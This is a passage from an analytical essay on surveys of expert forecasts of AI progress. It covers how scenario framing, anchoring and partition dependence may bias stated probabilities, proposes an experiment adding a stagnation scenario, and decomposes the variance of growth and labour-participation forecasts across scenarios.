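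| Superforecasters | Economic study | 38 | 40.5 (30.0–66.0) | 46.0 (30.0–55.0) | 10.0 (5.0–15.0) |
| | LEAP | 55 | 26.0 (15.0–33.8) | 54.0 (48.0–61.5) | 15.0 (10.0–27.8) |
| General public | Economic study | 401 | 30.0 (20.0–60.0) | 45.0 (30.0–55.0) | 19.0 (5.0–25.0) |
| | LEAP | 706 | 28.0 (20.0–35.0) | 49.0 (40.0–55.0) | 20.0 (15.0–28.6) |

Every group's median for the moderate scenario is close to 50%, which may owe something to its place in the middle.

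The medians for all experts in the economic study add up to only 90%. Nobody made a mistake, because the middle answer for each scenario can come from a different person. Suppose that three respondents give slow, moderate and rapid these probabilities:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Respondent C | 10% | 50% | 40% | 100% |
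| Median | 20% | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Average | 36.7% | 45.0% | 18.3% | 100% |

One respondent's high percentage for slow progress raises the average for that scenario a lot but doesn't change the median. The high answer for rapid progress has the same effect.

The choice between medians and averages can change which scenario ranks first. In the economic study, superforecasters' median was higher for moderate progress (46.0%) than for slow (40.5%), but their average was higher for slow (45.0%) than for moderate (42.4%). LEAP's figures for rapid progress, 23% in 2025 and 20% in February 2026, are not evidence of a decline, because the first is an average of vote shares and the second is a median of probabilities.

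### Why did LEAP's experts give rapid progress twice as much?

The median probability that all experts gave the rapid scenario was 10% in the economic study and 20% in LEAP. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 10% to 20% when only a few answers change. Rounding can't fully explain the difference, because the middle half of answers also moved up, from 5–20% to 10–30%. Karger and colleagues name two other possible causes, who was sampled and when.

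Economists made up 57% of the experts in the economic study and 23% of those in the LEAP comparison. This difference explains little, since LEAP's economists also had a median of 20%. The type of economist may matter more. LEAP recruited leading economists who work on AI. In the economic study, about 35% of the economists came from that group, and 62% were economists who work on growth and technology more broadly. People who choose to study AI's economic effects may well expect larger advances.

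Timing is a plausible cause of the gap because the economic study began in October 2025, and AI's software skills improved a great deal before LEAP's survey in February. But LEAP's experts had already given rapid progress an average of 23% in the summer of 2025. That figure was a vote share and may overstate the probability they had in mind, so it is only weak evidence that the gap existed by then.

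Experts' views of AI also seem to change slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to forecast AI's impact in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale. Among experts who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters moved more, from 7.50 to 7.89, but 74% of all participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. If experts changed their minds that little in nine months, a few months' difference in timing probably didn't double the probability they gave to rapid progress.

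Neither cause explains why high percentages for the slow scenario were more common in the economic study than in LEAP. In the economic study, at least a quarter of every group gave the slow scenario 60% or more. In LEAP, the top quarter of answers began at 40% among economists and lower in every other group. The general public's median for the slow scenario was nearly the same in both surveys (30% and 28%), but the top quarter of the public's answers began at 60% in the economic study and 35% in LEAP.

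Experience with forecasting may be part of the reason. The economic study recruited its public sample through an online research platform, whereas LEAP's public sample came largely from especially engaged participants in earlier studies, who may have learned to avoid extreme answers. LEAP panelists had also answered the vote-share question in 2025, and some may have kept thinking in vote shares. Someone 80% sure of slow progress could easily have expected only 65% of the panel to choose it. To test this, researchers could ask half of a new sample for vote shares and the other half for probabilities, then compare the answers.

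### When might the rapid scenario arrive?

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the spring 2026 survey does not give panelists' answers to this question, but the February probabilities put a rough limit on them. In February, the median expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance of being the panel's choice for 2030. Unless that expert's view changed in the spring, the year by which they think rapid progress is 50% likely should be after 2030.

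The summary gives dates for AGI, which readers could mistake for forecasts of the rapid scenario. The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median expert forecast for when this would happen was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. The institute asked for the probability of this majority agreement instead of a vote share.

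Multiplying the expert figures gives a probability of about 20% (0.80 × 0.25) for agreement on AGI by 2039. In February, LEAP's experts gave the same probability to "rapid" being the best match in 2030, nine years earlier. This is surprising at first, because the rapid scenario is harder to satisfy in several ways. It requires dexterous robots, which this definition of AGI does not, and its AI outperforms every human in several kinds of office work, while AGI has to beat only the 90th-percentile professional.

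AGI is harder to reach in other ways, since it must be commercially available and cover every mainly non-physical occupation. But the more important difference is probably that AI must meet a threshold to count as AGI, while the scenario question asks only which description fits best. A panel could choose "rapid" for a world in which AI outperforms all freelance engineers but still fails at plumbing, because neither of the other two descriptions fits better. The same panelists could correctly deny that AGI exists if AI remained worse than a good lawyer or accountant at even one large part of the job.

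## How do the scenarios on offer change the probabilities people give?

Two people with the same expectations about AI can give different percentages if one assigns them to three scenarios and the other to four. Psychologists have studied such effects since the 1970s, mostly by giving randomly chosen groups different versions of the same question. Because those questions were about UN membership, television habits and cars that wouldn't start, the experiments show what could happen when people answer a question about AI scenarios, but not how large the effects would be.

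### Anchors and hints

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the best-known anchoring experiment in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune that stopped at a number between 0 and 100 in front of each participant. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust too little. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

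A panelist who starts from the robots in the slow scenario and judges how far short of them AI will fall could likewise lower their estimate too little.

The LEAP averages that respondents in the economic study saw before answering could also have served as anchors. These were 29.8% for slow, 47.9% for moderate and 22.3% for rapid progress. The experts' medians for slow and moderate progress were very close, at 30% and 50%, but their median for rapid progress was 10%, less than half the average they had seen. Any anchoring was therefore too weak to keep all three answers near the averages. Respondents also had good reason to consider the views of 361 experts, whereas the wheel provided no relevant information.

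People can also take the answer options as a hint about what is normal. In *Response Scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz, Hans-Jürgen Hippler and colleagues asked 132 German adults how much television they watched each day. Some chose from a scale that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The others chose from one that ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half". With the low scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% with the high scale. Few people keep count of their viewing, and participants seem to have assumed the typical viewer was near the middle of the scale and placed themselves accordingly.

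The situation Yarrow worries about with the slow scenario is closer to this experiment than to the one with the wheel, because panelists know that researchers chose the scenarios. The wording encourages panelists to treat the three as a sensible range, since the authors call the moderate scenario a "middle-of-the-road future" and the names "slow" and "rapid" put the other two on either side of it. But LEAP's panelists know a lot about AI, and those with firm opinions have less need of such hints.

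### A pull towards equal shares

People tend to give the same event different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided into options. This is called partition dependence. For example, if you ask a friend who knows nothing about next week's weather which day will be hottest, she may give Sunday a probability of one in seven. If you ask her whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day, she may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start closer to one half.

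Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed in 2003 that the possibilities a question suggests can change the probabilities people give. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated four of their experiments and also give the original numbers. In one experiment, participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the candidate's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40% among the 32 people whose question suggested two possibilities, success or failure, and 23% among the 41 whose question suggested a field of candidates. The wording mattered even though the letter gave everyone some relevant information.

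Thinking of more possibilities can also raise the probability people give. In another of the 2003 experiments, people judged a group of outcomes that made up more than half of all the possibilities. Wording that suggested many possibilities raised their average answer from 61% to 72%, as expected if people lean towards giving each possibility an equal share.

These groups were small. The original job-candidate experiment had 73 participants, while Ding and Feldman estimated that 238 were needed to study the effect. They repeated the work with 603 Americans and found a weaker effect in the job question and most of the other probability questions. They found no consistent support for it in the remaining probability question or in an experiment where people decided whether to take a risky bet.

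Scenario surveys list the possible outcomes, a format Fox and Clemen (2005) studied in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*. They found that people's probabilities lean towards an equal share for each listed event, and suggest that people start from equal shares and adjust too little for what they know. This tendency was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

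Having money at stake and averaging many people's judgments don't reliably remove the effect. Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013), in *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, found it in a two-hour laboratory experiment and in a field experiment on basketball and World Cup football that ran for several weeks. Prices in real markets for economic statistics and horse races were also consistent with it. Averaging across a large panel can't cancel a pull that draws everyone towards the same shares, because it only cancels errors that go in different directions.

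*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes the pull with a model that combines a person's real support for an event with an equal share for each option. A simple version is:

Stated probability = w/n + (1 − w)p

Here n is the number of options, p is the probability the person would give without any pull, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 (no pull) to 1 (every option gets an equal share, whatever the person believes).

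*The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a theory of how people form such judgments, which might explain where w comes from. Under this theory, people call examples to mind and combine them with a starting assumption that all the options are equally likely. Suppose a panelist imagines seven futures, of which five match the slow scenario best, two match the moderate one and none match the rapid one. If her starting assumption counts as one extra future for each scenario, her answers are 6/10, 3/10 and 1/10. She gives rapid progress 10% even though she imagined no futures in which it happens. Her w is 3/10, because three of the ten futures come from the starting assumption. If she had imagined 97 futures, w would be 3/100, which fits the finding that knowledge weakens the pull.

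### What would a stagnation option change?

Suppose a panelist's real probabilities are 30% for stagnation, 40% for slow progress, 25% for moderate and 5% for rapid. Suppose also that w is 0.5, a value chosen for this example rather than measured. The table compares her answers when she is offered only the usual three scenarios with her answers when stagnation is added as a fourth.

| | Real belief | Answer with three options | Answer with four options |
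|---|---|---|---|
| Stagnation | 30% | Counts as slow | 27.5% |
| Slow | 40% | 51.7% | 32.5% |
| Moderate | 25% | 29.2% | 25.0% |
| Rapid | 5% | 19.2% | 15.0% |
| Moderate or rapid | 30% | 48.3% | 40.0% |

With three options, stagnation matches the slow scenario best, so her real probability for "slow" is 70%. Her stated probability is 0.5/3 + 0.5 × 0.70, or 51.7%.

Adding the fourth option lowers the combined probability she gives to moderate and rapid progress by about eight points, although her beliefs stay the same. Her answer is still ten points above what she believes, because moderate and rapid progress are two of the four options and she is pulled towards giving them half of the total.

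The size of the drop doesn't depend on what the panelist believes. Equal shares would give the two higher scenarios 2/3 of the total with three options and 1/2 with four, so the drop is w × (2/3 − 1/2), or w/6. Adding a stagnation option can therefore also move her answer further from her own view. If w is 1/2, a panelist who believes moderate or rapid progress has an 80% probability would say 73.3% with three options and 65.0% with four.

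Researchers could just as easily add a scenario faster than the rapid one. The panelist in the table would then give 52.5% to everything faster than slow progress. Under this model, no list of options is neutral, so a list of four is not inherently fairer than a list of three. The argument for including a stagnation scenario therefore has to be that experts consider stagnation possible.

### Possibilities that nobody lists

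In *Fault Trees* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked them to estimate the share of failures each would account for. The full diagram had six named causes and a catch-all, "all other problems", to which participants assigned an average of 7.8% of failures.

Other participants saw a shorter diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism. People with the full diagram gave these three causes 39.0% in total. In the shorter version, they belonged under "all other problems", so that category's share should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated the missing causes.

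A pull towards equal shares can explain only part of this. Vandalism received 5.1% in the full diagram, and w/7 can't be larger than that, so w could be at most 0.36 if it was the same for every cause. Even with w at 0.36, the catch-all in the shorter diagram should have received about 35%. People apparently also failed to think of causes that the diagram didn't show. Conversely, Fox and Clemen argue that earlier explanations for the car results, such as listed events coming to mind more easily, can't fully account for partition dependence. Both effects are therefore probably real.

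LEAP's question has no catch-all option, so the slow scenario has to serve as one. A panelist who reads that scenario's description of coffee-making robots may judge only how likely that world is and forget to add the worlds in which AI hardly improves. If the panelist in the table forgot stagnation completely, she would have 40% left for slow, 25% for moderate and 5% for rapid progress. Scaling these up from a total of 70% to 100% gives 57%, 36% and 7%. Moderate and rapid progress would together receive 43% instead of 30%, even without any pull towards equal shares.

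Adding a "none of these" option would probably not be enough, because people who saw the shorter car diagram had a catch-all and still gave it too little probability. Tereick's suggested option, for progress that falls short of all three scenarios, would be more likely to work if its description were as long and concrete as the others.

### Detailed stories and middle options

Describing an outcome in detail can also raise the probability people give it. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes experiments in which experts worked through scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan, including one in which Quebec left Canada. As the experts imagined how particular outcomes might come about, they considered them more likely, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was greater among "foxes", Tetlock's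 term for experts who draw on many ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but their open-mindedness may have made it easier for them to believe each story in turn.

The economic study would not reveal such an effect, because respondents' probabilities had to add up to 100%. Suppose reading the descriptions makes the three scenarios seem 60%, 60% and 30% likely. To reach a total of 100%, the respondent cuts them to 40%, 40% and 20%, and her final answers don't show that she first overestimated all three. Reading the descriptions doesn't make stagnation seem more likely, because it has no description of its own.

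People also tend to prefer the middle of three options. In *Choice in Context*, Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky (1992) asked people to choose a camera. When the options were a $170 model and a $240 model, half chose each. When other participants could also choose a $470 model, 57% chose the $240 one, now the middle option. This is weaker evidence about surveys than the other experiments, since camera buyers state a preference rather than estimate a probability. But a panelist who can't decide between slow and rapid progress may well feel that "moderate" is the safest place for most of her points.

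### Do the survey answers show these effects?

A pull towards equal shares doesn't explain why every group's median for the moderate scenario, including the public's, was between 45% and 55%. It would draw answers towards a third each, lowering any answer above 33%. If respondents said 50% despite this pull, their real probability for moderate progress must have been higher (about 57% if w were 0.3, for example).

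The low answers for rapid progress also limit how strong the pull can have been. Under the formula, the lowest probability an expert can state is w/3, even for a scenario she considers impossible. At least half of the experts in the economic study gave rapid progress 10% or less, so their w was at most 0.3. At least a quarter gave it 5% or less, so their w was at most 0.15.

The w of 0.5 in the worked example is therefore too high for most of those experts. For anyone with a w of 0.3 or less, adding a stagnation option would lower the combined answer for moderate and rapid progress by at most five percentage points through this effect. LEAP's February answers give a looser limit, since the median expert gave rapid progress 20%, which would allow a w of up to 0.6.

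The averages from the economic study are at least compatible with a weak pull.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Total distance from equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 30 points |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 35 points |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 39 points |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 42 points |

(The last column adds up how far each average is from 33.3%.)

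The public's probabilities are closest to equal shares and superforecasters' are furthest from them, as one would expect if knowledge and practice weaken the pull toward an even split. But the differences are small, and the public may simply expect faster progress. A group's average can also be near a third when its members disagree strongly and none of them gives equal shares.

The medians for the moderate scenario could reflect a preference for the middle option or real agreement that AI in 2030 will be roughly as the scenario describes. Any agreement was loose, since the middle half of experts' answers in the economic study ran from 30% to 60%. It is also a little suspicious that groups with such different knowledge of AI have nearly the same median, but this could be because respondents in the economic study had all seen LEAP's 47.9%, or because 50% is a natural answer for anyone who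 is unsure.

Tereick proposed another check in the discussion under *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Several other LEAP questions let respondents predict very weak AI or very little effect on society. He argued that if the choice of scenarios had a huge effect, the answers to those questions would visibly conflict with the scenario answers, unless the scenarios had changed them too, which he found implausible. He didn't think there was such a conflict. Yarrow found the questions hard to compare one to one. The check might catch a very large effect, but it could easily miss a shift of eight points when comparing a question about society with one about the best-matching scenario.

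### Why one version of a question isn't enough

Suppose the average panelist in a survey gives moderate or rapid progress a combined 48.3%. The panelists may believe that figure and feel no pull towards equal shares. But they would give the same answer if they believed 40.5% and the weight on equal shares, w, were 0.3, or if they believed 30% and w were 0.5. Asking more people would measure the 48.3% more precisely, but it would not show which of these explanations is right.

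A second version of the question with a stagnation option added would separate these cases, because the same three groups would then answer 48.3%, 43.3% and 40.0%. Murphy accepted the general point in his exchange with Yarrow, saying that framing is "always at play everywhere" and that researchers should try to limit its influence.

#### Tasks and occupations

In its 2023 survey, the research group AI Impacts gave AI researchers one of two versions of a question. Some estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when every occupation could be fully automated. The median date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, 69 years later.

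The direction of the gap is puzzling. If an occupation is a set of tasks, machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, so full automation of occupations should not come later. According to Yarrow's post and its discussion, the result surprised the survey's authors.

The 69-year gap reflects several differences between the questions, not just the change of one word, and some of them may have changed what the question meant. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them of work that is hard to automate. Only the "tasks" version included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Murphy also thought people could reasonably dispute that automating all tasks is the same as automating all occupations. Still, someone who saw only the 2047 figure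 would have had no reason to suspect that such a similar question could produce 2116.

#### Percentages and odds

Yarrow's other example was a question about human extinction by 2100, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in 2023. The median answer was 5% when people responded in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds as "1 in X" and saw the odds of some rare events, such as being struck by lightning. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The respondents were members of the public, not the experts and superforecasters in the institute's forecasting tournament.

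The two versions differed in both format and examples. The odds of a lightning strike may have acted as an anchor, so the result doesn't show what changing the format alone would do. Murphy objected that the case mainly concerned the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, and he was right that it is little help with the scenario question. Someone who thinks in whole percentages has almost no options below 1%, so a change of format can alter the answer by a huge factor while moving it by only five percentage points. A panelist who gives rapid progress 20% doesn't have this difficulty. A five-point shift would still matter, but it would change the answer to 15% or 25%, a much smaller proportional change.

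### An experiment on the lowest scenario

Murphy promised to share more about LEAP's framing tests. Researchers would have to vary the lowest scenario at random to measure its effect.

Half of the respondents would see the usual three scenarios. The other half would see the same three and a stagnation scenario of similar length, in which AI at the end of 2030 can do little more than at the time of the survey. Everyone would give the probability that each scenario will be the best match, without seeing anyone else's answers first. The researchers would compare the combined probability that each group gave to moderate and rapid progress.

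Adding a stagnation scenario below the slow one is better than replacing the slow one with it. Adding it keeps the lower boundary of "moderate" where it was, so a consistent respondent would take the probability for stagnation entirely out of "slow" and leave "moderate" and "rapid" unchanged. Replacing the slow scenario would move that boundary, so even a consistent respondent would have to change her probability for "moderate".

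The effects described above would produce different changes:

| Effect | What should happen when stagnation is added |
|---|---|
| No effect of the options | Moderate and rapid stay the same |
| Pull towards equal shares | Moderate and rapid fall by the same number of points |
| Neglect of unlisted possibilities | Moderate and rapid fall by the same proportion, so moderate loses more points |
| Preference for the middle | Moderate falls and slow holds up better than expected, because the two now share the middle |
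| Options taken as a hint | Moderate and rapid fall, and so do forecasts in later questions about AI |

The survey could then look for hints by asking people to forecast a measurable quantity, such as the length of software tasks that AI will complete in 2030. This forecast should fall too if reading about stagnation makes people more pessimistic, but stay the same if it only affects how they divide 100 points among the options. Several effects could occur together, which would make the results harder to interpret.

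#### How large an effect could the experiment detect?

LEAP's February survey had 231 experts, enough for two groups of about 115. The middle half of their probabilities for slow progress ran from 11.5% to 30.9%. If the answers followed a bell curve, their standard deviation (a measure of spread) would be about 14.4 percentage points. The combined probability of moderate and rapid progress varies by the same amount, because it equals 100% minus the probability of slow progress.

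Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. By that standard, the smallest effect they could reliably detect is:

2.8 × 14.4 × √(1/115 + 1/115) ≈ 5.3 percentage points

The true standard deviation is probably somewhat higher, because a few respondents give very high answers. If it is 20 points, the smallest detectable effect would be 7.4 points. The experiment could then detect the eight-point effect in the worked example, where w was 0.5, but it might well miss the five-point effect that a w of 0.3 would produce. A w of 0.15 would change the answers by only 2.5 points, and detecting that would take more than 1,000 experts.

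To make the effect easier to detect with the same 230 experts, one group could see the stagnation scenario while the other saw an extra scenario above "rapid". Equal shares would then give everything faster than slow progress a probability of 1/2 in the first group and 3/4 in the second, so the expected difference would be w/4 instead of w/6. If w is 0.3, that is 7.5 percentage points, which 230 experts would have a good chance of detecting. But nobody would answer the original question, so the result would show how strongly people respond to the options without directly measuring the bias in LEAP's published figures.

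LEAP's public sample is larger, and its answers for slow progress vary less. With 706 people, the researchers could detect an effect of about 2.3 points, but they couldn't assume the result applied to experts, because partition dependence weakens with knowledge. Members of the expert panel have already read the three scenarios and may remember them when they see a fourth. New experts would avoid this problem, but the institute would have to recruit them.

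## What does the spread of forecasts across scenarios show?

The choice of scenarios can change the probabilities people give, but those probabilities affect an overall growth forecast only if growth differs between scenarios. The 2026 economic study measured that difference and compared it with everything else that makes growth hard to predict.

### Who answered and what they forecast

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts to a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. About 3% (147) finished it, and the researchers kept the 69 economists and 52 AI experts who met their criteria. They also surveyed 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour. The answers therefore probably reflect more thought than most survey answers do, but they come from the few people willing to spend that long on the task.

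The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited. Correcting for this by giving more weight to experienced and North American respondents lowered the median growth forecast under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3% for 2030 and from 4.0% to 3.5% for 2050.

These are the economists' weighted median forecasts. Growth is the annual average over the five years up to the date shown.

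| Outcome | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth to 2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |

The outcome spread for growth is 1.3 percentage points in 2030 and 1.5 in 2050. Small differences in growth add up over decades. Karger and colleagues calculate that the US economy would produce $54.7 trillion a year by 2050 under the rapid forecasts, 25% more than the $43.7 trillion under the unconditional ones. Of all the groups, AI experts forecast the highest growth under rapid progress, but their medians of 3.7% for 2030 and 5.3% for 2050 are still far below the 30% annual growth that some economists have discussed.

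In their written explanations, economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also expected an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of power and chips to hold growth back. Some thought rapid progress could reduce GDP through social unrest, war or many people leaving work.

#### The slow scenario as a baseline

Labour force participation is the share of civilians aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. Economists expect it to fall even if AI progress is slow, partly because the population is ageing. They forecast a fall from 62% in February 2026 to 59.2% in 2050 under slow progress and to 55.0% under rapid progress. To estimate AI's contribution, Karger and colleagues treated the slow scenario as one in which AI displaces few workers, and attributed the 4.2-point difference between the two forecasts to AI.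 In a population of about 270 million, that is roughly 11 million workers, which they round to 10 million.

But AI can do some people's work in the slow scenario too, so some of the 2.8 points may also be due to AI. The estimated effect of rapid progress could be larger if it were measured against a stagnation scenario. The paper also warns that worlds with rapid progress may differ from worlds with slow progress in ways other than AI, in which case not all of the 4.2 points would be due to AI.

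### Do the ranges widen under rapid progress?

Respondents gave 10th and 90th percentiles for their unconditional forecasts and their forecasts under rapid progress, but not for their forecasts under slow or moderate progress. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the outcome will fall between her two percentiles.

One way to combine these ranges is to take the median of the economists' 10th percentiles and the median of their 90th percentiles, which gives roughly a typical economist's range. The other is to pool their full distributions, which is like picking an economist at random and then drawing an outcome from her forecast. The pooled range is usually wider because it includes disagreement between economists as well as each one's own uncertainty.

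| Economists' forecasts for 2030 | Typical range, unconditional | Typical range, rapid | Pooled range, unconditional | Pooled range, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.0% to 4.0% | 1.2% to 5.5% | 0.7% to 4.6% | 1.2% to 6.4% |
| Width in points | 3.0 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 5.2 |
| Labour force participation | 57.3% to 65.0% | 54.7% to 62.3% | 56.9% to 65.2% | 53.1% to 64.4% |
| Width in points | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.3 | 11.3 |

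For growth, both ranges widen by about 1.4 points under rapid progress. For participation, the typical range hardly changes in width, while the pooled range widens by three points. The typical economist seems about as sure of her participation forecast under rapid progress as without it, but economists' forecasts differ more from one another. This reading is approximate because the width of a range built from medians need not equal the median width. A reader who saw only the pooled ranges might conclude that each economist had become less certain about participation.

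The growth ranges also overlap a great deal. Even if AI progress is rapid, the typical economist gives growth a one-in-ten chance of falling below 1.2%, well under the 2.0% she expects if progress is slow. So someone who learned in 2030 that growth had been 2.5% could infer very little about which scenario had come true.

### Splitting the variance

Karger and colleagues measured this overlap with a variance decomposition. Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. The decomposition rests on a standard rule of probability:

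Total variance = average variance within the scenarios + variance of the scenario averages

In symbols:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S])

Here Y is the outcome, such as GDP growth, S is the scenario, Var is variance and E is an average weighted by probability. The last term is the between-scenario variance. It would be zero if average growth were the same in every scenario, and it would equal the total variance if each scenario led to one exact growth rate.

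To apply the rule, the authors fitted a bell curve to each respondent's three percentile forecasts of growth, unconditionally and under rapid progress. They had no ranges for slow or moderate progress, so they merged the two scenarios and calculated the mean and variance the merged scenario must have to fit the respondent's other answers. Then they pooled the respondents.

They also split each part of the variance by forecaster. These are the results for all experts' forecasts of growth to 2030.

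| Part of the variance | What it reflects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within scenarios, within forecasters | An expert's uncertainty about growth even if she knew the scenario | 79.1% |
| Within scenarios, between forecasters | Experts expecting different growth in the same scenario | 15.5% |
| Between scenarios, within forecasters | An expert's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 5.1% |
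| Between scenarios, between forecasters | Experts giving the scenarios different probabilities | 0.4% |

The between-scenario share is 5.4%, slightly less than the sum of the last two rows because of rounding. Someone who knew which scenario would come true would therefore still face, on average, almost 95% of the original variance.

The table also separates each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The two "within forecasters" rows add up to about 84% of the variance, which would remain even if all the experts gave identical answers. Only about 16% comes from disagreement. Summaries often merge the two. For example, one of the paper's own key findings is that "most disagreement reflects uncertainty about economic effects rather than AI capabilities", which a reader could easily misread as saying that experts are deeply divided over growth.

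Disagreement makes up a smaller share here than across LEAP's questions, where it makes up roughly half, perhaps because forecasters have decades of GDP data to start from. The survey showed that data prominently beside the question, and the authors acknowledge that respondents may have relied on it too much.

The balance is different for other outcomes and dates:

| All experts | One expert's uncertainty within a scenario | Disagreement within a scenario | Between scenarios |
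|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth to 2030 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.4% |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.6% |
| Participation, 2030 | 84.0% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Participation, 2050 | 44.7% | 51.5% | 3.8% |

For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement is larger than individual uncertainty. It is larger still among AI experts alone, where disagreement within scenarios accounts for 62% of the variance. The statement that uncertainty "dwarfs" disagreement fits economists' growth forecasts to 2030 well, but not AI experts' forecasts of participation in 2050. Differences between scenarios account for a small share of the variance in every row of the table.

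### Why do the scenarios account for only 5%?

With only two groups of scenarios, rapid and everything else, the between-scenario variance has a simple formula:

Between-scenario variance = p(1 − p) × (gap in average growth)²

Here p is the probability of rapid progress, which the economists put at 14% on average. Their forecasts imply that growth would be about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, so the between-scenario variance is 0.14 × 0.86 × 1² = 0.12. The total standard deviation of their forecasts is about 1.5 points, so the total variance is about 2.25. Differences between scenarios therefore account for 0.12 / 2.25, or about 5%, of the total variance.

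The remaining variance, 2.13, lies within the scenarios and corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.46 points. The next table shows the effect of changing these figures one at a time, then all together.

| Probability of rapid | Gap in average growth | Standard deviation within scenarios | Between-scenario share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1 point | 1.46 points | 5.4% |
| 50% | 1 point | 1.46 points | 10.5% |
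| 14% | 2 points | 1.46 points | 18.4% |
| 14% | 1 point | 0.73 points | 18.4% |
| 50% | 2 points | 0.73 points | 65.2% |

Raising the probability increases the share least, because p(1 − p) cannot exceed 0.25. Doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the uncertainty within each scenario, since only the ratio between them matters. The share can therefore be low even when forecasters expect AI to have an effect. A one-point rise in annual growth would be a major economic event, but recessions, wars and ordinary forecasting error can easily move a five-year average by more.

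If growth follows a bell curve, an unlikely scenario also can't account for most of the variance, however well it predicts growth. Even if the rapid scenario covered exactly the 14% of futures with the fastest growth, it would account for only about 41% of the variance. The economists' figure of 5% is far below that maximum.

#### An invented example with a share of 89%

Karger and colleagues illustrate their method with two imaginary forecasters for whom the scenarios matter far more.

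| Forecaster | Probability of rapid | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.0%, standard deviation 0.6 |
| B | 10% | 6.0%, standard deviation 0.9 | 2.4%, standard deviation 0.6 |

The average probability of rapid progress is 25%. A thinks rapid progress is four times as likely as B does, so A's growth forecast for that scenario gets four times the weight, and the pooled average is 7.6%. The pooled average for slow or moderate progress is 2.24%, which is 5.36 points lower. The between-scenario variance is therefore 0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39. The variance within scenarios is 0.66, so differences between scenarios account for 5.39 / 6.05, or 89%, of the total variance.

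The real economists' gap is less than a fifth as large, and the variance within their scenarios is about three times as large. The same scenario descriptions could produce both pairs of numbers, so the share depends as much on what forecasters believe about the economy as on how different the scenarios are.

The between-scenario share also depends on how extreme the rapid scenario is. Economists might have given a more extreme version a probability of 5% and expected growth to be two percentage points higher under it than otherwise. The between-scenario variance would then be 0.05 × 0.95 × 2² = 0.19, or about 8% of the same total, even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

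### Do experts disagree about AI or about the economy?

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, both from 2023. Karger and colleagues quote his explanation of why such estimates differ: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, forecasters broadly agree about how quickly businesses adopt AI and how well it can replace human services, but they expect very different AI.

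Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term, because he thinks it can do few valuable tasks reliably. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models in which growth keeps accelerating once AI automates both production and research. Karger and colleagues accept that these positions are partly compatible, because they rely on similar economic mechanisms but different assumptions about AI.

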